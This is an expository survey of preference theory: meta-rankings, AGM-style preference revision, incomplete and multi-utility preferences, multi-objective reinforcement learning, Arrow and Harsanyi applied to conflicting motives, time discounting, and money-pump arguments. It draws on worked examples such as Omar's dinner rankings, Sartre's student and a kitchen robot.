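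*Metrizable preferences over preferences* (Laffond, Laine and Sanver, 2020) discusses a well-known method, which orders rankings by their Kemeny distance from a person's own. This distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. In an example from Nana Noumi and colleagues, a manager ranks three job candidates a ≻ b ≻ c, but a colleague thinks the ranking should be b ≻ c ≻ a. They disagree about whether a should rank above b and whether a should rank above c, so the distance is two. If the manager had chosen b ≻ a ≻ c, they would have disagreed only about a and c. The distance would have been one, and the colleague would have been less displeased.

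Counting pairs treats every disagreement as equally serious. Lainé, Ozkes and Sanver (2015), in *Hyper-stable social welfare functions*, use a more cautious principle: one ranking is better than another if it agrees with the person's own ranking on every pair that the other does, and on at least one more. This leaves many rankings uncompared. Nana Noumi and colleagues instead let some disagreements count for more than others. Their main assumption is that a disagreement about a given pair counts the same whatever the two rankings say about other pairs.

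A weighted count of this kind can reproduce Omar's meta-ranking if we measure distance from curry ≻ fish ≻ lamb. We count a disagreement about curry and fish as 1, one about fish and lamb as 2, and one about curry and lamb as 4. The six rankings then have distances of 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, in the order of the table. So the only information the meta-ranking adds to Omar's ethical preferences is which disagreements matter more to him.

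However, these rules measure distance from a person's own ranking, so they always put that ranking first. If we applied them to Omar's actual tastes, they would put lamb ≻ fish ≻ curry first and the ranking he wishes he had last. Putting one's own ranking first is reasonable when a colleague judges a manager's decision or a citizen judges a government's priorities, but the rules then can't represent someone who wishes for different preferences. To represent Omar's wish, we have to measure from his ideal ranking, which we can't infer from his tastes.

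### Ranking comparisons

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, ask how a person should change his ranking once he has decided that part of it must change. They apply the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in 1985. According to that theory, a person who learns something that contradicts his beliefs should accept it, give up enough old beliefs to be consistent, and keep the rest. When Haret and Wallner apply this to preferences, the new information might be a moral rule or a second-order preference, and they assume that it always overrides the old ranking.

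Suppose Omar decides that he must rank curry above lamb. His old ranking contains two direct comparisons, lamb over fish and fish over curry, and he infers from them that lamb is better than curry. If he simply adds the new comparison, he gets a cycle in which lamb is better than fish, fish than curry, and curry than lamb. He has to give up at least one of the two direct comparisons, and Haret and Wallner suggest that he choose by ranking them:

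| Which comparison matters more to him | His revised ranking |
|---|---|
| Lamb over fish | curry ≻ lamb ≻ fish |
| Fish over curry | fish ≻ curry ≻ lamb |
| Neither | curry ≻ lamb, with fish unranked |

Omar's meta-ranking puts fish ≻ curry ≻ lamb above curry ≻ lamb ≻ fish, so he should stop preferring lamb to fish. Neither result is his ideal ranking, because the procedure makes only the changes that the new comparison requires. To reach the ideal, he would also have to decide that he prefers curry to fish and fish to lamb.

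With longer rankings, the procedure works through the comparisons in order of importance. Suppose Omar's old ranking is lamb ≻ fish ≻ curry ≻ salad, and he again decides that curry ranks above lamb. Lamb over fish matters most to him, and the other two direct comparisons, fish over curry and curry over salad, matter equally.

- He starts with curry over lamb and adds everything that isn't part of a cycle. All three of the other dishes stay above salad.
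- He tries to add lamb over fish. This causes no cycle, so he keeps it.
- He tries to add fish over curry. Since he now has curry above lamb and lamb above fish, this would complete a cycle, so he leaves it out.

He ends up with curry ≻ lamb ≻ fish ≻ salad. If several disputed comparisons are tied, he adds them all or, if that would cause a cycle, none of them.

Haret and Wallner show that this procedure follows from four conditions on how a person revises his preferences. He must accept the new information and otherwise use only his old direct comparisons, and he must keep everything that isn't in dispute. The other two conditions require his choices to be consistent across revisions. If he once keeps "lamb over fish" rather than "fish over curry", he doesn't do the reverse when he has to choose between those comparisons again. Anyone who meets all four conditions revises as if he had a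 ranking of his comparisons. One could therefore work out that ranking by asking him to make different revisions and seeing which comparisons he keeps.

The consistency conditions apply only when additional information doesn't change which old comparisons are compatible. Suppose Omar prefers lamb to fish, fish to curry, and curry to salad, in decreasing order of importance. If he then decides that salad ranks above lamb, he keeps the first two preferences and drops curry over salad. But if he also decides that curry ranks above lamb, he can't keep both of the first two. He drops fish over curry, which lets him keep curry over salad. His least important preference therefore survives the larger revision but not the smaller one, although its importance to him hasn't changed. Haret and Wallner's theorem excludes such cases.

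Revising more than once can also be a problem, because the procedure starts from a complete ranking and ties between comparisons can leave some dishes unranked against each other. Haret and Wallner say that ranking the comparisons without ties solves this. It does when the new information is a single comparison, but not always when there are two. Suppose Omar has the strict order of importance just described, and decides that curry ranks above lamb and salad above fish. He keeps lamb over fish, drops fish over curry and keeps curry over salad. Curry is then at the top and fish at the bottom, but the ranking doesn't settle whether lamb is above salad.

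A ranking of comparisons requires much less from a person than a full meta-ranking, since a ranking of twelve dishes has only eleven direct comparisons. But the theory takes for granted that the new comparison overrides the old ones, and doesn't explain why it should. It also assumes that a person who accepts a comparison then has that preference, whereas Omar may decide that curry ranks above lamb and still want the lamb at dinner.

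### When does another level add something?

The number of levels has no formal limit. Three dishes have six strict rankings, those six have 720 strict meta-rankings, and the number of ways to strictly rank those 720 has 1,747 digits. But we don't necessarily learn anything new about a person by adding a level, even though it allows more possible rankings.

If a rule derives each level from the one below, further levels add no information. Ordering rankings by their Kemeny distance from Omar's own is an example, because anyone who knows the rule and his ranking of dishes can work out the rest. Ji describes another such rule, proposed by the philosopher Sören Halldén in 1980, in which the value of preferring x to y is the difference in utility between them. In Halldén's thought experiment, brain surgery will leave a patient unable to tell water from petrol or unable to tell orange juice from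 grape juice, and he can choose which preference to keep. Suppose their utilities are 6 for water, −100 for petrol, 10 for orange juice and 9 for grape juice. Preferring water to petrol is worth 106 and preferring orange juice to grape juice is worth 1, so he should keep the preference for water. This is sensible advice, but it follows entirely from how much he values the drinks. As Ji objects, the rule also assumes that his existing preferences are ideal.

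In Jeffrey's theory, a third-order preference is another comparison between propositions. We could split each of Nina's four cases in two, according to whether she wishes to prefer abstaining. If both halves always had the same desirability, the third level would make no difference. But suppose that smoking and preferring to smoke is worth 6 with the wish and 8 without it. If she can't change her taste for cigarettes, she then has a reason to try to stop wishing that she could.

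A level can also add something in theory without making any difference that an observer could see. Ji takes preferring a preference to mean preferring to *behave* as if one had it. An agent ranks pairs (x, A), where x is an option chosen from menu A, using the formula

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

v represents the ranking of options that she thinks a person should ideally have, and r(A) is a reference option on the menu. She may be judging her own choices or someone else's. In one of Ji's examples, an investor wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate chose $10 over nothing, and another chose $20 over $30. If v is the amount of money and the reference is a coin toss between the two options, the first choice scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the second scores 20 − 25 = −5. The investor prefers the first candidate, who ended up with less money but chose the larger amount available.

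If the menu never changes, v(r(A)) is the same for every choice, so V ranks the options exactly as v does. Ji concludes that a second-order preference of this kind then looks just like a first-order preference, and criticises earlier work for concentrating on smokers who only ever choose between smoking and abstaining. Once menus vary, the second level can affect the ranking, because the same $20 would be a good choice from one menu and a bad one from another.

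Nina's wish was about what she prefers, but Ji's formula only represents a preference about how she chooses. If she abstained tonight while still preferring to smoke, the evening would be worth 4 in Jeffrey's table. If she abstained and preferred to abstain, it would be worth 10. Ji's formula gives both evenings the same value because she makes the same choice from the same menu.

Adding further levels also doesn't supply the missing rule that connects a meta-ranking to action. A ranking of the 720 possible meta-rankings might show which one Omar should want to have, but he could still order dinner by the tastes he has, by his ideal tastes or by the best tastes he can reach. A theorist who has a rule for choosing among these can apply it to Omar's existing meta-ranking without adding levels.

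## What do multi-objective and incomplete preferences represent?

Omar decided that curry ranks above lamb but had no view about which of his old comparisons mattered more, so his new ranking left fish unranked against both. The completeness axiom rules out gaps like this. Some theorists drop the axiom so that a conflict can stay unresolved. Others keep a separate score for each of an agent's objectives and combine the scores only when the agent has to choose.

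### A gap is not a tie

Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, as with two identical ten-dollar notes. If so, adding a cent to one should make them prefer it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies this test to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He prefers neither option. Suppose he then learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he thought. Call the original options Join and Stay, and the improved one Join+.

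- He prefers Join+ to Join.
- If he were indifferent between Join and Stay, transitivity would require him to prefer Join+ to Stay.
- He still has no preference between Join+ and Stay, so he was not indifferent between Join and Stay.

This is the small-improvement argument. It shows that the student's preferences are incomplete, provided that he has noticed the improvement and is not just unsure which option is better. Epistemicists, a minority, hold that hard choices are hard only because of what we don't know. Wang replies that the choice would still be hard if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. That reply addresses doubt about the consequences, but the student might know them all and still be unsure how much each should count. A small improvement wouldn't settle that doubt either.

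He can't rank these two particular options, but that doesn't make patriotism and family love incomparable in general. If the Free French needed him only to carry one parcel, and his mother would die without him, he could easily rank the options.

### Agreement among several utility functions

A single utility function can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or in some order. A set of functions can. In a multi-utility representation,

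x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set.

If some functions put x higher and others put y higher, the two options are unranked. Suppose the student scores each option for the war effort and for his mother's welfare, and thinks that any weight w between 0.4 and 0.6 on the war effort is reasonable, with the rest on his mother. Each weight gives a utility function:

| Option (war effort, mother) | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
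|---|---|---|---|
| Join (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Join+ (9, 2) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Stay (2, 8) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Join+ ranks above Join under every weight, but whether either ranks above Stay depends on the weight. He would prefer joining only if its war-effort score rose from 8 to at least 11. The wider the range of weights, the larger the improvement he would need.

Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without completeness in 1962. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences over lotteries have a multi-utility representation if they satisfy the other standard axioms, and that the set of utility functions is essentially unique. Their theorem covers any finite set of prizes and many infinite ones, but it does not extend to every case. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory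 on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, show that a common form of the continuity axiom is not enough to guarantee such a representation when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions.

The theorem does not specify what the functions represent. In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) lists possible interpretations, including uncertainty about one's own tastes, several selves, and a planner's partial knowledge of someone else's preferences. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whom Wang follows, treat each function as one permissible way to rank the options, and compare a conflicted person to someone with a jury in his head. So a set of functions that rank the options differently may represent a person's inner conflict, or an observer's rough knowledge of the preferences of someone who isn't conflicted.

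It also doesn't settle what the student should do. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) proposes objectives that leave some options unranked for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions, partly because the people who supervise them may be torn between aims they can't trade off. When such a system faces unranked options, it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal. If the student chooses freely each time, they could swap Join+ for Stay and then Stay for Join, which would leave them worse off, as in a money pump.

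Danan describes a two-stage rule for societies whose members have incomplete preferences. Where all the functions agree on a ranking, the rule follows it. Otherwise, it ranks each option by the function least favourable to it. For the student, Join and Stay then tie at 4.4, and Join+ beats both with 4.8. The second stage always gives an answer, but it violates Independence. A coin toss between Join and Stay is worth 5 at every weight, so the student would strictly prefer the toss to either option, although he considers the two equally good. Under Independence, the toss would be as good as each of them.

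### Evidence that people have gaps

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. Such experiments are hard to design because a forced choice can't show that a person has no ranking of the two options. Cailloux and Destercke's *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2017) describes two ways around this. Deparis and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two options. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted a pair as unranked if a person would pay a small price to postpone the decision.

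Neither method is conclusive. Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty when asked. A person might also pay to postpone a decision because she expects to learn something useful, or because she dislikes deciding.

Cailloux and Destercke count someone as preferring one option only if the attraction stays the same when irrelevant details change, and they rely mainly on the many cases psychologists have found where it doesn't. In a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues, one programme would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people were instead asked to fill in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 12% preferred the complete clean-up. Pollution,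 the more prominent criterion, apparently counted for more when people chose than when they filled in the figure.

By Cailloux and Destercke's definition, this shows that preferences are incomplete. But the two groups contained different people, and each person may have had a complete ranking when answering. The study is better evidence that the weight people give to a criterion depends on how the question is asked.

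### Policies with more than one score

AI researchers face a similar problem when they want a system to pursue several objectives. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward for each action. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. The agent learns a policy with a high expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less. The reward is normally a scalar (a single number). In *multi-objective* reinforcement learning it is a vector with one number per objective, so each policy has several expected totals.

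Suppose a kitchen robot cooks for Omar and has three policies, with these scores over a year:

| Policy | Health | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Health food every night | 10 | 0 |
| Omar's favourites every night | 0 | 10 |
| A compromise dish every night | 4 | 4 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy on the list is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. When every weight from 0 to 1 is allowed, the multi-utility ranking is the same as Pareto dominance. As the range of weights narrows, more pairs are ranked, and with a single weight the ranking is complete.

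The robot needs a rule for choosing among the three:

- A linear weighting multiplies health by w and enjoyment by 1 − w, and adds the results. The policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Since 10w and 10(1 − w) add up to 10, at least one of them is 5 or more, so the compromise never wins.
- A lexicographic rule compares health first and uses enjoyment only to break ties. It selects the health food.
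- A max-min rule ranks each policy by its worse score. These are 0, 0 and 4, so it selects the compromise.
- A threshold rule might require a health score of at least 3, then maximise enjoyment. It also selects the compromise.

A designer who wants the compromise dish cannot get it by changing w. If the dish scored 6 on both objectives, equal weights would select it.

### Expected scores and actual outcomes

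The robot could also toss a coin on 1 January to decide between a year of health food and a year of favourites. The expected score on each objective is then 5. If the max-min rule applies to expected scores, the coin toss beats the compromise by 5 to 4. But whichever way the coin lands, Omar has a year with a score of 0 on one objective. If the rule first takes the worse score in each outcome and then averages these scores, the toss is worth 0 and the compromise is worth 4.

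Only the first of these two versions fits expected utility theory. Taking the worse score in each outcome gives a utility function, u = min(health, enjoyment), and the robot can maximise its expected value. A robot that applies max-min to expected scores isn't maximising the expected value of any utility function, because it ranks health food and favourites equally, at 0, and the coin toss above both. Under expected utility, the toss would be worth the average of the two, and so the same as each.

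If Omar instead tosses the coin every night and the scores add up over the year, he will almost certainly average close to 5 on each. Both versions of the rule will then favour the nightly toss over the compromise dish.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that we can understand intelligence as serving the maximisation of reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept much of this but deny that the reward can be a single number, or scalar. They quote Silver's group as saying that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that a general method for maximising scalar reward would also handle special cases, such as several objectives.

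Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. Linear weightings can't select every Pareto-optimal policy, and a scalar can't in general represent a lexicographic ordering. They also see a practical advantage in separate scores. If Omar's doctor tells him to put his health first, a robot that has learned about both objectives can switch policies at once, whereas one trained only on a weighted total has to learn again.

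Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less convincing. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and drink to a thirsty one, so even if the brain measures all value on a single scale, the relative weights of food and drink vary with the animal's state. This rules out fixed weights, but a scalar reward could still depend on how hungry the animal is. Vamplew and colleagues also grant that an agent trained on one scalar might develop several internal rewards, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced animals with hunger, thirst and pain. They think it is more practical to build the separate rewards in.

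Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that the answer depends on what counts as a task. If the task is to make one policy optimal, a scalar reward can nearly always do it. The designer can give the robot a reward of 1 for serving the compromise dish and 0 for anything else. But this reward treats every other policy as equally bad, and learning systems in complex settings rarely find the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly.

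They prove that, by that standard, a scalar reward can express a rule for combining objectives only if the rule is equivalent to a linear weighting. Their theorem covers Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Such rewards cannot express lexicographic, max-min or threshold rules on expected scores, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Machines can still learn some of these rules with other algorithms.

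Skalse and Abate find a similar limit for risk. A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Expected utility theory represents this caution with a function that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. They show that, with ordinary discounting, no Markovian reward reproduces such a function across all possible sequences of states and actions. This result counts against the claim about risk that Vamplew and colleagues quote.

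Part of the difficulty is memory. Whether the next healthy meal improves Omar's worse score depends on which score is behind, and a Markovian reward can reflect this only if the state includes the running totals. With the totals included, we could reward the robot whenever the lower one rises. But this wouldn't help with max-min on expected scores, because Omar's history doesn't include what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

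### Hard choices and common measures

Scoring options on several objectives is not enough for an agent to recognise a hard choice. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal if cake is one of the objectives, yet nobody finds the choice between them hard. Two baskets of fruit can also both be Pareto-optimal when the shopper is indifferent between them.

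Systems that maximise a weighted sum never face hard choices. The planner in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted costs for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios and don't claim that the results are ethically correct. If two paths tie, any improvement to one breaks the tie, so the planner's preferences have no gap under the small-improvement test.

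Wang tentatively proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights, and having it prefer one option to another only when all the models rank it higher. This is a multi-utility representation. It would pass the test, but someone still has to decide which weights to include. If 0.6 is allowed and 0.61 is not, the boundary of the gap is as precise as the single weight the designers wanted to avoid.

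Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that multi-objective methods only postpone the problem, because the system still has to choose one Pareto-optimal policy when it acts. It can use an implicit weighting, which assumes the common measure that value pluralists deny. It can pick arbitrarily, which Spizzirri thinks abandons the claim to follow human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale.

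The objection to arbitrary choice is strongest when the system chooses from all the Pareto-optimal options, including the cake. It is weaker if the system has already discarded every option that some other option beats on all reasonable weightings. A person who can't rank two holidays doesn't betray her values by picking one. For the student, though, tossing a coin seems wrong, and Wang thinks the student should try to form a preference by deliberating.

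The student could resolve his choice by narrowing the range of weights. If he came to think that the war effort deserved a weight of at least 0.5, Join would be at least as good as Stay at every remaining weight and better at all but one, so he would prefer to join. The representation describes him before and after this change but not his reasons for it. Wang holds that a person who deliberates in this way remakes himself, and that no current AI agent can revise its own objectives in a comparable way.

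### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions that gives the weighing a stage of its own. It has three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** Separate procedures score or rank the options, one for each evaluative concept, such as health or honesty.
2. **Commensurate.** Another procedure combines these evaluations into an overall ranking as far as it can. The result may depend on the context and may leave some options unranked.
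3. **Decide.** A final procedure works out what to do, given that ranking and its gaps.

Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. One evaluation favours staying and the other favours leaving. If the person can't say how much security their freedom is worth, the second stage leaves the options unranked, and the third stage has to handle unranked options. Multi-objective reinforcement learning can implement this scheme, with the vector reward as the first stage and, for example, a lexicographic rule as the second.

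The proposal can show where a conflict lies. Two people may agree that an option is healthy and unpleasant but weigh these facts differently, or they may weigh them alike but disagree about how healthy the option is. A utility function can't distinguish these cases because it gives only the result. The proposal is a framework that doesn't yet predict choices, because it doesn't specify how people put different considerations on a common scale or when they fail to.

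It also has no obvious place for akrasia. The third stage is supposed to produce behaviour that approximately satisfies the ranking from the second, so acting against that ranking can only be an error of approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do allow people to store earlier decisions as habits and act on them without going through every stage again. Ruth's after-dinner cigarette could be a habit she formed before she decided to stop. But this fits someone who lights up absent-mindedly better than it fits Ruth, who thinks as she lights up that she would do better not to.

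### Weights that shift

A model that keeps separate scores for health and pleasure can show that Ruth is torn and Carl isn't, which you can't see from their net preferences. But if a fixed rule combines the scores, the model still describes someone who does what she judges best. Suppose abstaining scores 10 for health and 0 for pleasure, and smoking scores 0 and 10. If Ruth gives health a weight of 0.7 and pleasure 0.3, abstaining beats smoking by 7 to 3, and she abstains. Allowing a range of weights doesn't let the model represent her smoking against her own judgement either. If the weight on health ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the two options are unranked, so she has no overall judgement for her smoking to violate.

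To represent her akrasia, we need two weights at the same moment:

| | Abstain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement (0.7 on health) | 7 | 3 |
| Action (0.3 on health) | 3 | 7 |

This describes her correctly, but only in the way that Gul and Pesendorfer's two functions did. If we pick the weight of 0.3 only because she smoked, it explains nothing, but it becomes informative if it also fits her other choices. For example, it implies that she would turn down a stale cigarette that scores only 4 for pleasure, since 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 is less than the 3 for abstaining.

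We would then need to know why the weights differ. Craving may raise the value of a cigarette, as hunger raises the value of food. But if craving changed Ruth's judgement too, she would have changed her mind since the morning, so the explanation has to be that craving affects what she does but not what she thinks best. The beach study shows that weights can depend on whether people are choosing or matching. But people gave *more* weight to the prominent criterion when they chose, so if health is the prominent criterion for Ruth, choosing should have made her more likely to abstain.

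Two weights also don't show whether she smokes freely. The weight of 0.3 might describe a person who could have acted on 0.7 or one who couldn't, and only the first is akratic.

Ruth also wishes she gave health as much weight in her actions as in her thinking. This is a preference about the weights themselves, so representing it would require a ranking of possible weights, much like Omar's meta-ranking.

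## Can conflicting motives yield coherent choice?

Ruth gives health a different weight when she acts than when she thinks. But even someone who always acts on her judgement has to combine several motives into one choice, and some natural ways of doing this don't produce a ranking.

### Voting inside one head

In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth:

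| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | a | b | c |
| Looks | b | c | a |
| Wealth | c | a | b |

Suppose a student prefers whichever partner is better on two of the three criteria. She prefers a to b (for intelligence and wealth), b to c (for intelligence and looks), and c to a (for looks and wealth). Her preferences are circular, although each criterion alone ranks the partners transitively. Seventeen of the students chose in exactly this pattern.

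Kenneth Arrow had proved a few years earlier that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem is about voters in a society, but the mathematics is the same if we put a person's motives in their place. We want a rule with four properties:

- It gives the person a complete and transitive ranking, however her motives rank the options.
- If every motive ranks x above y, so does she.
- Her ranking of x and y depends only on how her motives rank those two, and not on where they put a third option.
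- No motive is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences she always adopts whatever the others favour.

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all four conditions. The kitchen robot's lexicographic rule, which compares health first and uses enjoyment only to break ties, satisfies the first three but makes health a dictator.

A person may be able to avoid cyclic preferences more easily than a society can. Majority voting among motives produces cycles only when the motives disagree in particular ways. If three motives all concern how large a dessert to order, and each has a favourite size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it, majority voting gives a transitive ranking. Arrow's rules also use only the order in which each motive ranks the options, not how much it favours one over another. Comparing the strength of one's own motives seems less mysterious than comparing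 the strength of two people's preferences, which economists have often doubted anyone can do. If each motive scores the options on a common scale, the person can rank the options by their total scores, and that ranking can't contain a cycle.

### Harsanyi's fixed weights

John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that under certain conditions a person has to add up the scores. He too was writing about society, but we can again read "motive" for "citizen". Suppose that each motive ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the person does too, and that she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all her motives are. Then, apart from a constant, her utility function must be

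U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u belongs to a motive and each w is a fixed weight. If she also prefers a lottery whenever some motive favours it and none opposes it, all the weights can be positive.

In the proof, the indifference condition implies that U depends only on the list of expected utilities that a lottery gives her motives. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each motive the average of its two expected utilities. She also obeys expected utility theory, so the toss must give her the average of her two utilities. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

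Conflicting motives can therefore produce coherent choice, but only if they trade off at fixed rates. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine those rates, so it wouldn't help Sartre's student. It also rules out some preferences people might reasonably have. Suppose a musician has one free evening, and one of her motives favours practising while another favours seeing friends. If the two plans have the same weighted total, so does a coin toss between them, and she can't prefer the toss because it gives both motives a chance. (In 1967, Peter Diamond made the corresponding objection about fairness between people.) She could drop expected utility theory for her overall ranking, in which case the theorem would no longer apply.

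### Motives that discount differently

Fixed weights run into another difficulty when motives differ in patience. Suppose a person has two motives that value the same rewards. One multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, and the other by 0.5. Each discounts at a constant rate, so neither is dynamically inconsistent on its own. With equal weights, they combine as follows:

| Delay | Patient motive | Impatient motive | Average |
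|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 days | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

A constant discount factor of 0.70 would give 0.49 after two days, not 0.53. So although both motives discount at constant rates, their average doesn't.

Suppose she can choose between 10 units of reward tomorrow and 14 the day after. Today, the first is worth 0.70 × 10 = 7 and the second 0.53 × 14 = 7.42, so she plans to wait. If she weighs her motives equally again tomorrow, the 10 units will be worth 10 and the 14 units 0.70 × 14 = 9.8, so she will take the 10. She behaves as if she were present-biased, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting, though neither of her motives is.

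A trader could also leave her worse off. If she holds a claim to tomorrow's 10, she would pay 0.3 today to exchange it for the 14. Tomorrow, she would pay another 0.1 to change back. She would then have her original claim and 0.4 less.

She can avoid this by keeping today's weights on the two streams of reward. By tomorrow, the patient motive's half share will have shrunk to 0.45 and the impatient motive's to 0.25, which is a split of 64% to 36%. At those weights, a day's delay multiplies value by 0.757, so 14 is worth 10.6 and she waits as planned. But the split keeps shifting toward the patient motive, which has more than 99% of the weight after ten days, even though the other motive is as impatient as ever. She has to choose between treating her motives equally every day and keeping to her plans.

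In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis (2023) proves that, given some plausible axioms, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine objectives with different discount factors. An artificial agent with such objectives also has to track how far each objective's weight has shrunk, which takes one extra number per objective.

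### Exploiting a cycle

Money pumps are the usual argument that preferences *ought* to be coherent. A student with May's cycle who holds a would pay a little to exchange a for c, a little more to exchange c for b, and more again to get back to a. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that this version isn't convincing if she knows which trades are coming. She would stop at c, because accepting the second trade would lead her to pay for a.

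He therefore changes the order of the offers. The trader now makes up to three, and leaves as soon as the student accepts one. First, she can pay a small fee to keep a and be left alone. Then she can have b in exchange for a, and finally c in exchange for a. If she refuses everything, she keeps a for nothing. She reasons backwards:

- At the last offer, she would take c, since she prefers it to a.
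- Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with c. She prefers b, so she would take b.
- Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with b. She prefers a, even after the fee, so she pays.

She falls into the trap because she looks ahead. This is strong evidence against combining motives by majority vote, at least for a person whose past refusals don't affect what she chooses next.

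### Exploiting a gap

It is much less clear that anyone can exploit incomplete preferences. Sartre's student did not rank staying at home (B) against either joining the Free French (A) or an improved version of joining (A+). His preferences would therefore allow him to swap A+ for B and then B for A, which would leave him worse off than when he started.

Elliott Thornley used a case like this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI safety researchers had often cited theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley replied that no theorem proves this claim about agents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies, and the one cited theorem about preferences that does involve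 them assumes completeness.

Nothing forces the student into the money pump, since he could just as well refuse each swap. He can also adopt a policy of never choosing an option he considers worse than one he has already turned down. If he has given up A+ for B, he then keeps B when someone offers him A. This policy never requires him to act against a preference, because he doesn't prefer A to B. Thornley's argument assumes that the student's strict preferences are transitive, that he knows which trades are coming, and that he can predict his own later choices. If he doesn't know about the trades, his loss may be due to ignorance rather than his preferences.

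Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump doesn't force anyone, and constructs one that does. Let A− be slightly worse than A, and B− slightly worse than B, with every version of A still unranked against both versions of B. The student holds A+, and the trader again leaves once he accepts an offer:

| Offer | What he gets if he accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | A− |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B− |
| He refuses all four | A+ |

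At the fourth offer, he might take B− or keep A+, since he prefers neither. So refusing the third offer could leave him with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't get him anything he prefers to B. Gustafsson argues that he must then play safe and take B. His choice at the second offer is therefore between A− and B, and again he might take either. Refusing the first offer could leave him with A−, which is worse than A, and couldn't get him anything he prefers to A, because he would take B at the third offer rather than hold on to A+. So he takes A, though he could have had A+ by refusing every trade.

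The argument depends on the principle that what it is rational to do now doesn't depend on options that are no longer available, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Thornley's policy violates this principle. A student who follows the policy won't take B− at the fourth offer, because he has just turned down B. Refusing the third offer then carries no risk, so the rest of the argument fails. For Gustafsson, an option the student gave up earlier is a sunk cost, and it would be odd for it to matter now. But ignoring sunk costs is sensible because considering them usually makes people worse off by their own lights. In this case, the student loses nothing by considering them and ends up worse off if he doesn't.

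Gustafsson and Thornley also ask different questions. Gustafsson asks whether rationality requires complete preferences, so he counts a preference as irrational if it would force a mistake in any possible situation, however unlikely. Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. For his purposes, it is enough that an agent with incomplete preferences could easily learn to avoid such mistakes.

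### Why gaps might close

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth used incomplete preferences to argue for subagents. He described a system that swaps one option for another only if it prefers the second. Such a system can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable, and he showed that it behaves like a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. This is the multi-utility representation, with the extra rule that the committee keeps what it has when its members disagree.

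Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdrew part of this. Their committee has two members who share a pizza, and who could equally be two motives in one person:

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Both committee members, John and David, prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

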